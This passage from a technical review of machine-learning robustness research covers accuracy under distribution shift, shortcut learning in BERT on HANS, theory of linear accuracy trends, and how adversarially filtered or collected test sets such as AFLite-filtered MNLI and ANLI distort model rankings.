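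Larger models and larger, more varied pre-training datasets raised the peak. At its peak, the best model also correctly classified 10% of the ImageNet test images that every model in a large comparison group of ordinary models had misclassified. Those images made up 4.8% of the test set.

Effective robustness can fall while accuracy rises. The researchers' fitted line predicts 57% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for a model with 70% on ImageNet, and 69% for one with 80%. Suppose a model scores 70% on ImageNet and 60% on ImageNetV2 halfway through fine-tuning, then 80% and 69% at the end. It has improved on both tests, but its effective robustness has dropped from about 3 points to zero. The real models' accuracy also kept rising on both tests while their effective robustness declined.

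The findings on when to stop fine-tuning therefore conflict less than they appear to. Tu and colleagues measured accuracy itself, and the image models also became more accurate on the shifted data with further fine-tuning. In both cases, longer fine-tuning is the better choice for someone who wants the highest accuracy on shifted data. However, the image models' advantage over other models with the same ImageNet score shrank during fine-tuning. Once that advantage was gone, ImageNet scores predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy as well for pre-trained models as for any others.

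This difference in measurement is only part of the explanation. Between the third and tenth passes, BERT's MNLI score hardly changed while its HANS score rose, so its effective robustness on HANS would have risen too. The rest probably depends on where the useful information comes from. On HANS, models learn to resist the shortcut from rare examples in the fine-tuning data, which they learn last. The image models' advantage came from pre-training, and fine-tuning may gradually replace what they had learned with patterns that work best on the benchmark. Awadalla and colleagues' finding that more SQuAD examples reduced effective robustness fits this account.

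Attempts to preserve the advantage failed, which suggests that simple forgetting is not the cause. Mixing ImageNet images into the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning of a model pre-trained on ImageNet left it with 63% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 39% without the mixing, but preserved no more effective robustness. Fine-tuning on only the hardest CIFAR-10 images gave a higher peak but lower final accuracy.

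The trade-offs that Teney and colleagues found on tissue samples suggest that longer training does not always raise accuracy on shifted data. The best point to stop training therefore depends on the shift.

### One hundred runs of the same model

The same model and training data can produce very different adversarial scores. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, with three passes through the data each time. All 100 runs started from the same pre-trained weights. They differed only in the starting weights of the small final layer and in the order of the training examples. The accuracies are in percent:

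| Test items | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| HANS, word-overlap counterexamples | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| HANS, subsequence counterexamples | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| HANS, constituent counterexamples | 3 | 24 | 13 |

Accuracy varied even more on some templates. One tests whether a model can tell subject from object, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. With 1,000 items per template, chance differences in the test items would move a score by only a few points. Accuracy varied much less on counterexamples with passive sentences, where no run scored above 4%.

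On MNLI, by contrast, the runs mostly agreed on individual examples. All 100 runs answered the same 6,526 of the 9,815 test pairs correctly and the same 526 incorrectly. On average, two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs. The MNLI examples evidently allowed the models to learn different rules for sentences like those in HANS.

These results show that one model's MNLI score cannot precisely predict its HANS accuracy. Runs within about a point of each other on MNLI differed by up to 50 points on the word-overlap counterexamples. An average over many runs can still be predictable, so the results do not undermine the finding that stronger pre-trained models tend to do better on HANS.

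The results from repeated runs make small differences between single runs hard to interpret. The word-overlap counterexamples are a sixth of HANS, so a 50-point difference on them changes the overall score by about eight points. That is nearly as large as the nine-point difference between published HANS scores for BERT-base. Chance could explain much of a gap that size between two single runs, but less of it when one of the scores is an average of five runs, as Tu and colleagues' score is.

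Fine-tuned image models can vary in the same way. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes models that judge whether two shapes are the same. Runs of the same model differed only in the order of the training examples. For two of the best models, most of the five runs did well on all three shifted test sets, but one or two did much worse on all three.

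Variation between runs also affects newer language models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed caused about twice as much variation in scores as the limited number of test questions did. The usual error bars reflect only the number of questions, so they would make some chance differences look real.

### Why the runs fall into two groups

McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can end in many solutions that fit the training data equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a run finds. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the same 100 models and found that they form two groups.

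Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how wrong a model's answers are. The loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights and low ground means few errors. To see whether two finished models lie in the same valley, Juneja and colleagues mixed their weights:

mixed weights = α × (weights of model A) + (1 − α) × (weights of model B)

They moved α from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth and measured the loss at each step. If it stays low, A and B are in the same valley. If it rises in between, a ridge separates them. They measured the ridges between all pairs of runs on ordinary MNLI examples and grouped the runs accordingly, without using HANS. The accuracies below are averages in percent:

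| | Larger group (88 runs) | Smaller group (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| HANS, word-overlap counterexamples | 30.1 | 9.6 |

The smaller group appears to treat sentences largely as unordered collections of words. Runs in the larger group make more use of grammar, which helps them on the word-overlap counterexamples but can also mislead them, because a model must recognise the grammatical units in a sentence to follow the constituent shortcut. Runs that did well on the constituent counterexamples tended to belong to the smaller group and to have lower MNLI scores, whereas higher MNLI scores went with better results on the word-overlap counterexamples.

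The averages of the two groups and the spread within each imply that group membership explains only about 30% of the variance in accuracy on the word-overlap counterexamples. Within the larger group, the standard deviation is still 11 points.

Even the half-point difference on MNLI seems systematic, since it is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger group. But differences of this size can also be meaningless. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found that, for fully trained CIFAR-10 models, variation between runs came from nearly independent errors on individual images, so picking the run with the highest benchmark score would not have given a better model for new images.

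Juneja and colleagues also found two groups among 100 models fine-tuned on QQP. The group that scored higher on QQP did only slightly better on PAWS, with an F1 score of 43.6 against 42.4. During fine-tuning, some models near the boundary moved into the better group, while those deep inside the worse group became more firmly settled there. The runs lasted only three passes through the training data, so they do not show whether the much longer fine-tuning that Tu and colleagues used would have moved those models out of the worse group.

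BERT runs that do well on the word-overlap counterexamples differ from those that do badly mainly in the late layers. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten runs with the best results on these counterexamples and the ten with the worst. They joined the early layers of one run to the later layers of another and tested the combined model on MNLI. Joining two good runs or two bad ones reduced accuracy almost not at all, whichever layer they were joined at. Joining a good run to a bad one also reduced accuracy little at earlier layers, but reduced it significantly in about the last quarter of the network. The good and bad runs therefore encoded similar information about the sentences and differed mainly in how they used it.

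This suggests that the worse runs failed more because of how fine-tuning used BERT's pre-training than because of a limit in the pre-training itself. Juneja and colleagues weakened the grouping by training the final layer alone before adjusting the whole network, so that every run began from nearly the same place, but accuracy on the word-overlap counterexamples shifted only slightly. RoBERTa models showed no clear grouping and did much better on these counterexamples, so more pre-training may also make the result depend less on luck.

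### Repeating the pre-training

The 100 runs shared one set of pre-trained weights. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) repeated BERT-base's pre-training 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the text, and then fine-tuned each model on MNLI five times.

Two models fine-tuned from the same pre-training run agreed on 93.6% of MNLI examples, compared with 90.1% for two models from different runs. On the HANS counterexamples, agreement was 88.3% for the same run and 81.9% for different runs. Accuracy on those counterexamples varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pre-training run.

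By comparison, doubling pre-training from one to two million steps raised average MNLI accuracy only from 83.7% to 84.4%. Sellam and colleagues could detect that gain reliably because they compared the two lengths within the same five pre-training runs. Researchers comparing just two models, each pre-trained once, could easily mistake a lucky run for an effect of more pre-training on HANS accuracy.

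The risk is greatest for small differences. A 20-point range on the counterexamples is about 10 points on HANS as a whole, because the other half of the items are easy for every model. RoBERTa-base beats BERT-base by nearly 12 points, which is more than that range. But it beats BERT-large by less than three points, a gap that chance in pre-training could easily produce, even though Tu and colleagues averaged each score over five fine-tuning runs.

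## Theory of when the two accuracies move together

Benchmark gains carry over to some shifted test sets but not others, and several groups of researchers have tried to derive when each should happen. Most of their proofs concern linear classifiers, which choose a class by the sign of a weighted sum of the input's features. Neural networks are much more complicated, so most of these researchers also tested in experiments whether their conclusions hold for real models.

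### Why the accuracies fall on a line

Miller and colleagues derived the straight line from a simple model of data. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the two classes form round clouds of points centered on μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. In the shifted data, the first center moves to αμ + βΔ, the second moves to the opposite point, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Δ is a direction chosen at random. The accuracies of any linear classifier then satisfy:

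Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(benchmark accuracy) + (β/γσ) × overlap

The overlap is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and Δ, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Without the last term, every classifier would lie exactly on one line. With many dimensions, the last term almost vanishes because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. In 100,000 dimensions, the overlap is within 0.009 of zero at least 95% of the time.

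This argument fails if someone chooses Δ after seeing a classifier. With α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, a random shift lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95% on the benchmark to about 88%, while a shift aimed directly against its weights lowers it to 74%. A second classifier with the same benchmark accuracy, but whose weights overlap the first one's by only 0.2, would still score 85% under the shift aimed at the first. So in this setup, an adversarial shift hurts a classifier more the more that classifier resembles the adversary model, and the benchmark score does not measure that resemblance. In a simulation, Miller and colleagues broke the trend by aiming a shift at one classifier, even though the shift was only 3% as long as the random one.

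Pre-training can also break the assumption if the pre-training data contain information about Δ. The model's weights are then no longer independent of the shift, and the model can end up above the line. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 training examples from a third source that resembled the shifted data. Shifted accuracy rose and benchmark accuracy fell.

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* derives the linear trend from two conditions that do not depend on the shape of the data. The first is that better models get right nearly everything that weaker models do. In pairs drawn from 66 ImageNet models, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of the images. For about three-quarters of the pairs, the figure was less than 5%. The second condition is that, when items are grouped by which models solve them,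 the shift does not greatly change each group's share of the test set. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, these shares shrank by at most about 31% or grew by at most about 38%, give or take less than a percentage point.

Neither condition is enough alone. Suppose three models solve 60%, 70% and 80% of a benchmark, and each solves every item the weaker ones solve. If the shifted test set has a much larger share of items that only the two better models solve, and no items that only the best one solves, the models could score 50%, 90% and 90% on it.

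A test set of items that an adversary model got wrong violates the second condition completely, because it excludes every item that model solves. The derivation therefore gives no reason to expect a straight line on ANLI or ImageNet-A, and the bend in the ImageNet-A results is consistent with that.

### What fine-tuning keeps from pre-training

To study which failures pre-training can prevent, Cohen-Wang and colleagues analyzed logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier. Training minimizes the total of log(1 + e^(−y w·x)) over the training examples x, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and w is the classifier's weights. Gradient descent changes the weights in many small steps, each of which lowers the total. In this setting, pre-training affects only the starting weights.

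They make two assumptions. The training inputs lie in a subspace, meaning that they do not vary at all in some directions. The loss also has a lowest value, which rules out data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. With a suitable step size, the result is then:

final weights = w* + the part of the starting weights perpendicular to the subspace

Here w* depends only on the training data. Each descent step is a sum of multiples of training inputs, so it stays in the subspace they span. The loss has a single lowest point within this subspace, which descent reaches from any start. Descent doesn't change the component of the starting weights orthogonal to this subspace.

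In an invented example, a classifier uses two features to tell cats (+1) from dogs (−1). The first is +1 for photographs taken indoors and −1 for those taken outdoors. The second is the color of the animal's eyeshine, which is +1 for cats, −1 for dogs and 0 in daylight, because eyeshine is visible only at night. All the training photographs were taken by day. Cats appear in three-quarters of the indoor ones and dogs in three-quarters of the outdoor ones.

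The loss is lowest when the first weight is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. The second feature is always 0 in training, so the second weight keeps its initial value.

| | Starting weights | Final weights | Day, usual settings | Day, settings reversed | Night, settings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | (0, 0) | (1.10, 0) | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Pre-trained | (0, 2) | (1.10, 2) | 75% | 25% | 100% |

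Pre-training helps the classifier at night, when it encounters something absent from the training data, but does not correct the bias toward indoor cats. Training would have moved the first weight to 1.10 even from a starting value of −5. Pre-training can also do harm. If it had set the second weight to −2, the classifier would get every night photograph wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a real case of an unhelpful starting point, in which a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 remained highly sensitive to tennis balls, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10.

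Both classifiers in the table score 75% on the benchmark because, in the theorem, the training data alone determine how a classifier treats in-distribution inputs, so pre-training cannot raise accuracy on them. Real networks also learn which features to use. The theorem leaves this out, and the omission matters, since pre-training raised BERT's MNLI score by almost 17 points. The theorem is better read as an account of effective robustness, the advantage that remains between models with the same benchmark score.

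Cohen-Wang and colleagues drew the rule of thumb from the theorem that pre-training can help with inputs that could not reasonably have come from the training distribution (an out-of-support shift), but not with a bias among inputs that could have (an in-support shift). This rule is broader than what they proved. In the example, an input of (5, 0) would be unlike anything in the training data, but it still lies in the subspace the training data spans, so the starting weights would not affect the model's prediction for it.

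### Tinted, flipped and sketched images

To test the rule, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made four altered versions of ImageNet:

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
| Label frequencies | 500 of the classes make up 20% of the images | The same classes make up 80% | In-support |
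| Unseen tint | No tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

They trained one network from scratch on each version and fitted the baseline to its accuracies at different stages of training. They then fine-tuned two pre-trained networks of the same architecture in several ways. These networks had close to zero effective robustness on both in-support shifts but substantial effective robustness on both out-of-support shifts.

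The first result did not depend much on the strength of the bias, except that pre-trained models showed some effective robustness when 90% of the training images had their class's tint. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted images were then so rare that the shift was nearly out-of-support, and that pre-trained models generalized better from the few there were.

Very light fine-tuning also gave effective robustness to the spurious tint. CLIP, one of the pre-trained networks, had learned to match images with text and could classify ImageNet photographs before any fine-tuning. When fine-tuned with a low learning rate or for only a few passes through the data, it stayed close to that unbiased starting point. But these settings generally gave lower accuracy on both the benchmark and the shifted images, so anyone choosing settings by accuracy would reject them.

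There was a similar contrast between natural shifts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted lines to the accuracies of 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, then compared them with 55 models that others had pre-trained and fine-tuned on it. The largest pre-trained model had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on two billion image-text pairs. No model scored more than 1.80 percentage points above the line on ImageNetV2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's, but some models were far above it on ImageNet Sketch, which has drawings of the same classes.

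For a finer test, they trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from shifted ones and used it to split each shifted test set into images that could pass for ImageNet photographs and images that could not. On the drawings, and on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, pre-trained models had much higher effective robustness on the images that could not pass, even after adjusting for difficulty. However, the comparison relies on a small number of images that could pass, only 162 of about 50,900 drawings and 588 of 30,000 renditions.

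The split put 8,080 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 photographs in the out-of-support group, and pre-training hardly helped on either group. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls there because the photographs are harder, not because they are novel. That is plausible, but it also means that we can't predict how much pre-training will help just from knowing that a shift is out-of-support.

Some shifts combine both problems. In the satellite dataset FMoW, the test images come from later years than the training images, and some regions are underrepresented. Pre-training gave some effective robustness, as did retraining the final layer on data balanced by region. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images, and combining them worked best. Miller and colleagues had found no clear departure from the line on this dataset, even for CLIP with only its final layer trained. The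 benefit may therefore depend on the pre-trained model and how it is adapted.

### Sixty-four photographs

If pre-training handles novelty but not bias, a small unbiased dataset might be better for fine-tuning than a large biased one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task is to classify whether a person is blond. 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut. They divided the photographs into blond women, other women, blond men and other men, and measured accuracy on the group where a model did worst.

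Fine-tuning CLIP on CelebA gave very little effective robustness compared with models trained from scratch. The researchers then built a dataset of 64 images by pairing 32 photographs of women with copies edited to show the opposite hair color. They kept only the edits inside the hair region, so nothing else about the person could predict the label.

CLIP fine-tuned on these 64 images had high overall accuracy and high effective robustness, even though none of the images showed men. Models trained from scratch on the same kind of data were also robust, but needed many more examples to reach similar accuracy. Pre-training therefore helped here, but only once the fine-tuning data no longer contained the shortcut.

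### When a test set exposes a shortcut

A shifted test set can also fail to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a shift does reveal this. They call a test set misspecified if it is meant to measure such reliance but does not meet the conditions. An earlier abstract, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that the shortcut must either reverse its correlation with the label in the shifted data or become much weaker relative to the noise.

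How much weaker is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an input has two features, a real signal and a shortcut. Each averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with independent random noise of standard deviation 1. Three classifiers all use the signal fully but give the shortcut no weight, half weight or full weight. Only the shortcut changes in the shifted data:

| Shortcut in the test data | No weight | Half weight | Full weight |
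|---|---|---|---|
| As in training (the benchmark) | 84% | 91% | 92% |
| Half as strong | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Absent | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| Reversed | 84% | 67% | 50% |

When the shortcut is half as strong, the classifiers that rely on it still beat the one that ignores it, so a researcher would see no reason to avoid shortcuts. The classifier that gives the shortcut full weight falls behind the one that gives it no weight only when the shortcut has less than about 41% of its original strength. In the last two rows, the ranking is the reverse of the benchmark ranking. Accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold because relying on the shortcut raises a model's benchmark accuracy but lowers its accuracy on the shifted data.

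Salaudeen and colleagues then audited widely used collections of shifted test sets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. On many of them, ordinary training also did as well as or better than methods designed to avoid shortcuts. The researchers attribute both findings to the choice of test sets. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that shortcuts were also a concern in CivilComments, a collection of online comments. As an example of what such test sets can miss, the article describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs that had learned to look for the chest tube doctors insert after diagnosis, so it could overlook patients who had not yet been treated.

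The researchers recommend choosing test sets without accuracy on the line and not averaging results over several datasets. They also suggest looking for natural events that break a correlation, such as a pandemic. In separate work, Salaudeen and colleagues developed OODSelect, which searches test sets with a positive overall trend for subsets where the trend reverses.

The absence of a linear trend is only a rough sign that a test set breaks a shortcut. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the trend, although it changed no shortcut. Nor does a positive trend prove that a test set leaves the shortcut intact, if the models differ in more than their use of it. HANS breaks the word-overlap shortcut by design, but the five BERT and RoBERTa models that Tu and colleagues trained ranked in the same order on MNLI and HANS.

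The invented example can reproduce this too. Suppose pre-training makes the real signal twice as strong, and the classifier weights both features to maximize benchmark accuracy. It then scores about 99% on the benchmark and 91% with the shortcut reversed, compared with 92% and 50% for the full-weight classifier in the table. It still uses the shortcut, but the shortcut now rarely outweighs the signal. Benchmark gains can carry over to a test set built against the shortcut if they come from better use of the real signal, but not if they come from heavier reliance on the shortcut.

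### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

Besides shortcuts, wrong labels in the training data can cause a negative relationship between the two accuracies. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen when the data also contain many nuisance features, which are features unrelated to the task.

A model that fits every training label must also fit the wrong ones. The real signal cannot explain the wrong labels, so the model must memorize them by putting small weights on nuisance features. On new data from the same source, these weights reduce accuracy only slightly because their effects mostly cancel out. If a shift moves many nuisance features against the weights at once, the effects add up and can outweigh the signal.

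For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues proved that the chance of the shift overturning a positive answer is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

Here n is the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights. γ measures how far the average shift pushes these features against the weights, σ measures how much the shift varies, and C is the highest score that the classifier gives to any input. The bound requires C to be no larger than τγn, so that the average shift can overturn even the most confident answer. With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, the lower bound on the error on these inputs is 22% for a classifier that uses 50 nuisance features and 99% for one that uses 100.

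When some labels are wrong, more training data can reduce accuracy on shifted data, because a larger training set with the same error rate contains more wrong labels for the model to memorize. In simulations with one real signal and 299 nuisance features, larger training sets always improved in-distribution accuracy, but they reduced accuracy on shifted data when the labels were noisy.

Sanyal and colleagues found the same reversal in two image tasks. One used handwritten digits whose color partly predicted the label. The two accuracies rose together when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. The other used satellite images in which the region predicted the label. The researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and fine-tuned more than 400 models, all of them pre-trained on ImageNet:

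| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Perfect | Positive |
| Noisy | Perfect | Negative |
| Noisy | Imperfect, for example because training stopped early | Positive but weaker |

Pre-training did not prevent the reversal in the second row, but the experiment included no models trained from scratch, so we can't tell whether pre-training made the reversal smaller. The label noise was also very heavy, so the result shows that a reversal is possible but not how common it is. On these datasets, the reversal required a shortcut as well as label noise.

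During long fine-tuning, BERT kept improving on HANS while it slowly fitted the counterexamples in MNLI. A counterexample looks much like a wrongly labeled example during training, because both contradict a pattern that holds for nearly all other examples. Fitting these exceptions helps if their labels are right and can hurt if they are wrong, but the benchmark score may barely change either way.

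### Two opposite claims about pre-training

Tu and colleagues say that pre-trained models learn better from rare counterexamples but cannot extrapolate to patterns missing from the fine-tuning data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe nearly the opposite benefit, saying that pre-training helps with extrapolation but not with biased data.

Part of the disagreement could come from the choice of measure, since Tu and colleagues reported accuracy and Cohen-Wang and colleagues reported effective robustness. A pre-trained model that moves up the line improves on counterexamples but has no effective robustness, so both findings could be true of the same model.

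A rough calculation suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Drawing a line on the probit scale through the two models without pre-training that Tu and colleagues list, BERT from random weights and ESIM, gives the following, in percent:

| Model | MNLI | HANS | HANS predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 48 | +14 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 48 | +23 |
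| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 48 | +26 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 48 | +29 |

A line fitted to only two models is a poor baseline, and this one is extrapolated 11 points beyond the better model. A model that always follows the shortcut scores 50% on HANS whatever its MNLI accuracy, so the true relationship might be flat at first and then bend upward, as it does on ImageNet-A. If so, any model with 85% or more on MNLI would show some of this apparent robustness. Still, the values are too large to dismiss, and distinguishing accuracy from effective robustness does not resolve the conflict on HANS.

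Cohen-Wang and colleagues address this conflict by comparing the HANS results with their own exception, the dataset in which 90% of images had their class's tint. When counterexamples are very rare, the shift is almost out-of-support, and pre-training can help a model extrapolate from the few it has seen. MNLI fits this description because only about one training pair in 540 is a complete counterexample to the word-overlap shortcut, compared with roughly one image in ten in the tint experiment.

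But rarity cannot be the only factor. Blond men make up under 2% of CelebA, and pre-training gave very little effective robustness there. Counterexamples are even rarer in QQP than in MNLI, yet the same rough calculation for PAWS gives only 2 to 9 points.

The removal experiments are harder to reconcile with the rule of thumb. Taking the high-overlap counterexamples out of MNLI should have made HANS more clearly out-of-support, which is where pre-training is supposed to help. Instead, most of the pre-trained models fell to near chance. The theorem fits this result better. Word overlap still varies among the remaining pairs, so a linear classifier would learn its weight for overlap from them, whatever its starting weights. The theorem also implies only that pre-training can matter outside the subspace, not that it will improve accuracy there.

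Two differences between the text and image experiments may explain the rest. The first is what the models could do before fine-tuning. CLIP could already name the objects in ImageNet, and it could carry that ability over to drawings and upside-down photographs. BERT had learned a lot about English but had not been trained on inference labels, and its final layer started from random weights. It had to learn from MNLI how grammar and word overlap relate to entailment, and without the counterexamples it learned the shortcut.

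The other difference is how hard the counterexamples are to learn from. A network trained from scratch on CelebA can detect hair color well but still errs by relying on the shortcut, so pre-training has little to add. To learn from a sentence pair with the same words in a different order, a model has to represent who did what to whom. BERT from random weights apparently did this badly even after training on all of MNLI, while pre-trained BERT did it well enough to learn from a few hundred complete counterexamples and many partial ones. On this account, pre-training helps against a shortcut when it makes the real signal easier to detect and the fine-tuning data contain some evidence that the signal matters. Neither group tested this directly. One test would be to vary the share of counterexamples over the same range in a text dataset and an image dataset, with from-scratch models accurate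 enough to serve as a baseline.

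## Experiments that change how the test set is built

A model's score on an adversarially constructed test set depends partly on which model was used as the adversary. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and both miss 50 of the same questions. On a test set made of the first model's 100 errors, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 50%. A test set made of the second model's errors reverses these scores. The two models have the same benchmark score, so the 50-point gap comes entirely from the choice of adversary. To measure this effect in practice, researchers have kept the tested models fixed and changed the adversary.

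### How AFLite filters a dataset

The largest of these experiments used AFLite, the filter that Le Bras and colleagues applied to SNLI. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it to build a dataset in which a model works out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The filter behind Swag had retrained its adversary model in every round, which took a lot of computation. AFLite fine-tunes the adversary only once:

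1. Fine-tune the adversary model on a small part of the data, then discard that part. For WinoGrande, this was 6,000 of 53,000 examples.
2. Use the adversary to turn every remaining example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it.
3. Train a simple linear classifier on the embeddings of a random subset and let it predict the labels of the other examples. Do this many times with different subsets.
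4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, as long as the scores reach a set threshold.
6. Go back to step 3 with what is left. Stop when few examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to the desired size.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) used 20 random subsets and a threshold of 0.8. If the classifiers made ten predictions of an example's label, the example would be removed with nine correct predictions and kept with seven.

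AFLite can remove shortcuts that nobody has identified beforehand, which Le Bras and colleagues count as an advantage over earlier methods that could remove only known ones. But AFLite cannot distinguish shortcuts from skills. If an adversary model handles negation well, its embeddings make examples about negation easy to classify, so AFLite removes those examples too.

### Eighteen adversaries

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used AFLite with 18 different adversary models to filter MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice commonsense datasets, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. The adversaries were all pre-trained transformers, ranging from a small one that scored 60.2% on MNLI to a version of DeBERTa that scored 90.8%.

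Phang and colleagues changed the procedure so that it filtered the test items without learning from them. The linear classifiers were trained only on training examples, and any test item that reached the threshold was removed at once. They then fine-tuned all 18 models separately, tested each one on every filtered set, and averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs and three filtering runs.

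The first round usually removed more than half of the items. Stronger adversaries generally left harder sets. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45% on MNLI, where chance is 33%, although most had scored between 80% and 90% before. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most models stayed far above chance. Phang and colleagues suspect the models had not mastered those two tasks as thoroughly, so the filter found fewer easy items.

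The ranking of the models changed from one adversary to the next, especially on MNLI and SNLI with strong adversaries. Some of this must be noise, because after the strongest filtering all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on those two datasets, and adjacent models in the ranking were only about 0.6 points apart on average. If 1,000 items were left, chance alone could move a score by three points either way. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where the scores stayed further apart, the models that did better on the full set still tended to do better on the filtered one.

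Nearly every model fell in rank when tested on a set filtered by a copy of the same pre-trained model. Most fell by several places, and none rose. Noise does not explain this, because it would have moved some models up. The tested copy and the filtering copy were fine-tuned separately, so their common weaknesses must come largely from the architecture and pre-training they shared. A benchmark score contains no information about this drop in rank.

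The weakest models, by contrast, did slightly better on three of the four datasets as the adversary got stronger. One explanation Phang and colleagues offer is that weak models rely on shortcuts. Filtering with a weak adversary then leaves counterexamples to these shortcuts, on which other weak models do worse than chance. A strong adversary answers many of those counterexamples correctly, so the filter removes them. If this is right, filtering with a stronger model produces a harder test set but a poorer test of whether models rely on known shortcuts.

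### Items on which people disagree

Annotators often disagree about the test items that survive a strong filter. Five crowd workers labeled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and the official label is one that at least three chose. Phang and colleagues found that the stronger the adversary, the less the workers had agreed on the surviving items. Agreement was consistently high on the items the filter removed in its first round.

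Low agreement can mean that an item is difficult, has more than one reasonable answer, or has the wrong label. Phang and colleagues could not separate these cases, but accuracy is a poor measure in all three. Suppose that 60% of all people would call a sentence pair neutral and 40% would call it an entailment. A random panel of five would have a majority for "neutral" only about 68% of the time. On a test set full of such pairs, a model that always predicted the majority view of the whole population would score about 68%, and a gap of a few points between two models near that level would mean little.

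These items could still be useful if scored differently. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for them and asking models to predict the distribution of people's answers.

### Questions written against a model

Phang and colleagues also tested their models on ANLI and AdversarialQA, two sets collected with a model in the loop. Annotators wrote the ANLI examples in three rounds, with BERT-large as the adversary in the first and RoBERTa-large in the second and third. Before each round, the adversary was trained afresh on MNLI, SNLI and the ANLI examples collected so far, so the annotators had to find mistakes that the earlier examples had not corrected.

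AdversarialQA applies the method to reading comprehension, in the same format as SQuAD. It has three parts, each written against a different model: BiDAF (a pre-BERT network), BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. Unlike the rounds of ANLI, the parts do not build on one another.

Phang and colleagues fine-tuned their models only on non-adversarial data, using MNLI and SNLI for the ANLI test and SQuAD for the question-answering test. On the first round of ANLI, about half of the models were at chance and the stronger ones were well above it. On the second and third rounds, most were at chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better.

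RoBERTa-large, the adversary in those two rounds, scored well below chance. It had the sixth-highest MNLI score of the 18 models, yet it did worse than models with far lower MNLI scores. The writers had collected exactly the items that a RoBERTa-large model got wrong, which explains the below-chance score. The tested copy was fine-tuned differently from the copies the writers faced, which is probably why it did not score zero.

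On AdversarialQA, the parts written against stronger adversaries were harder for all the models, but almost every model had an F1 score above 20.

The best defense of such test sets, also from these results, is that the items were not easy for other models either, so they don't expose only the quirks of one adversary. Stronger models also tended to do better on both collected sets, so benchmark scores were still somewhat predictive. The evidence for this is weaker than for filtering, because only two of the adversaries were among the 18 models, and neither was as strong as the adversaries that had distorted the rankings most. Phang and colleagues advise against judging a set's difficulty by its own adversary's score. They think combining several adversaries might spread the penalty more evenly, but it would not remove the bias toward contentious items, which appeared with every adversary.

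Samuel Bowman, who also worked on that study, and George Dahl raised a more basic objection in *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021). They argue that adversarial collection guarantees that current models will do badly, but not that the test measures the intended ability. The test can leave out skills the adversary already has, even if the task requires them, and adversarial collection does not by itself make the labels reliable.

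### Photographs chosen to fool CLIP

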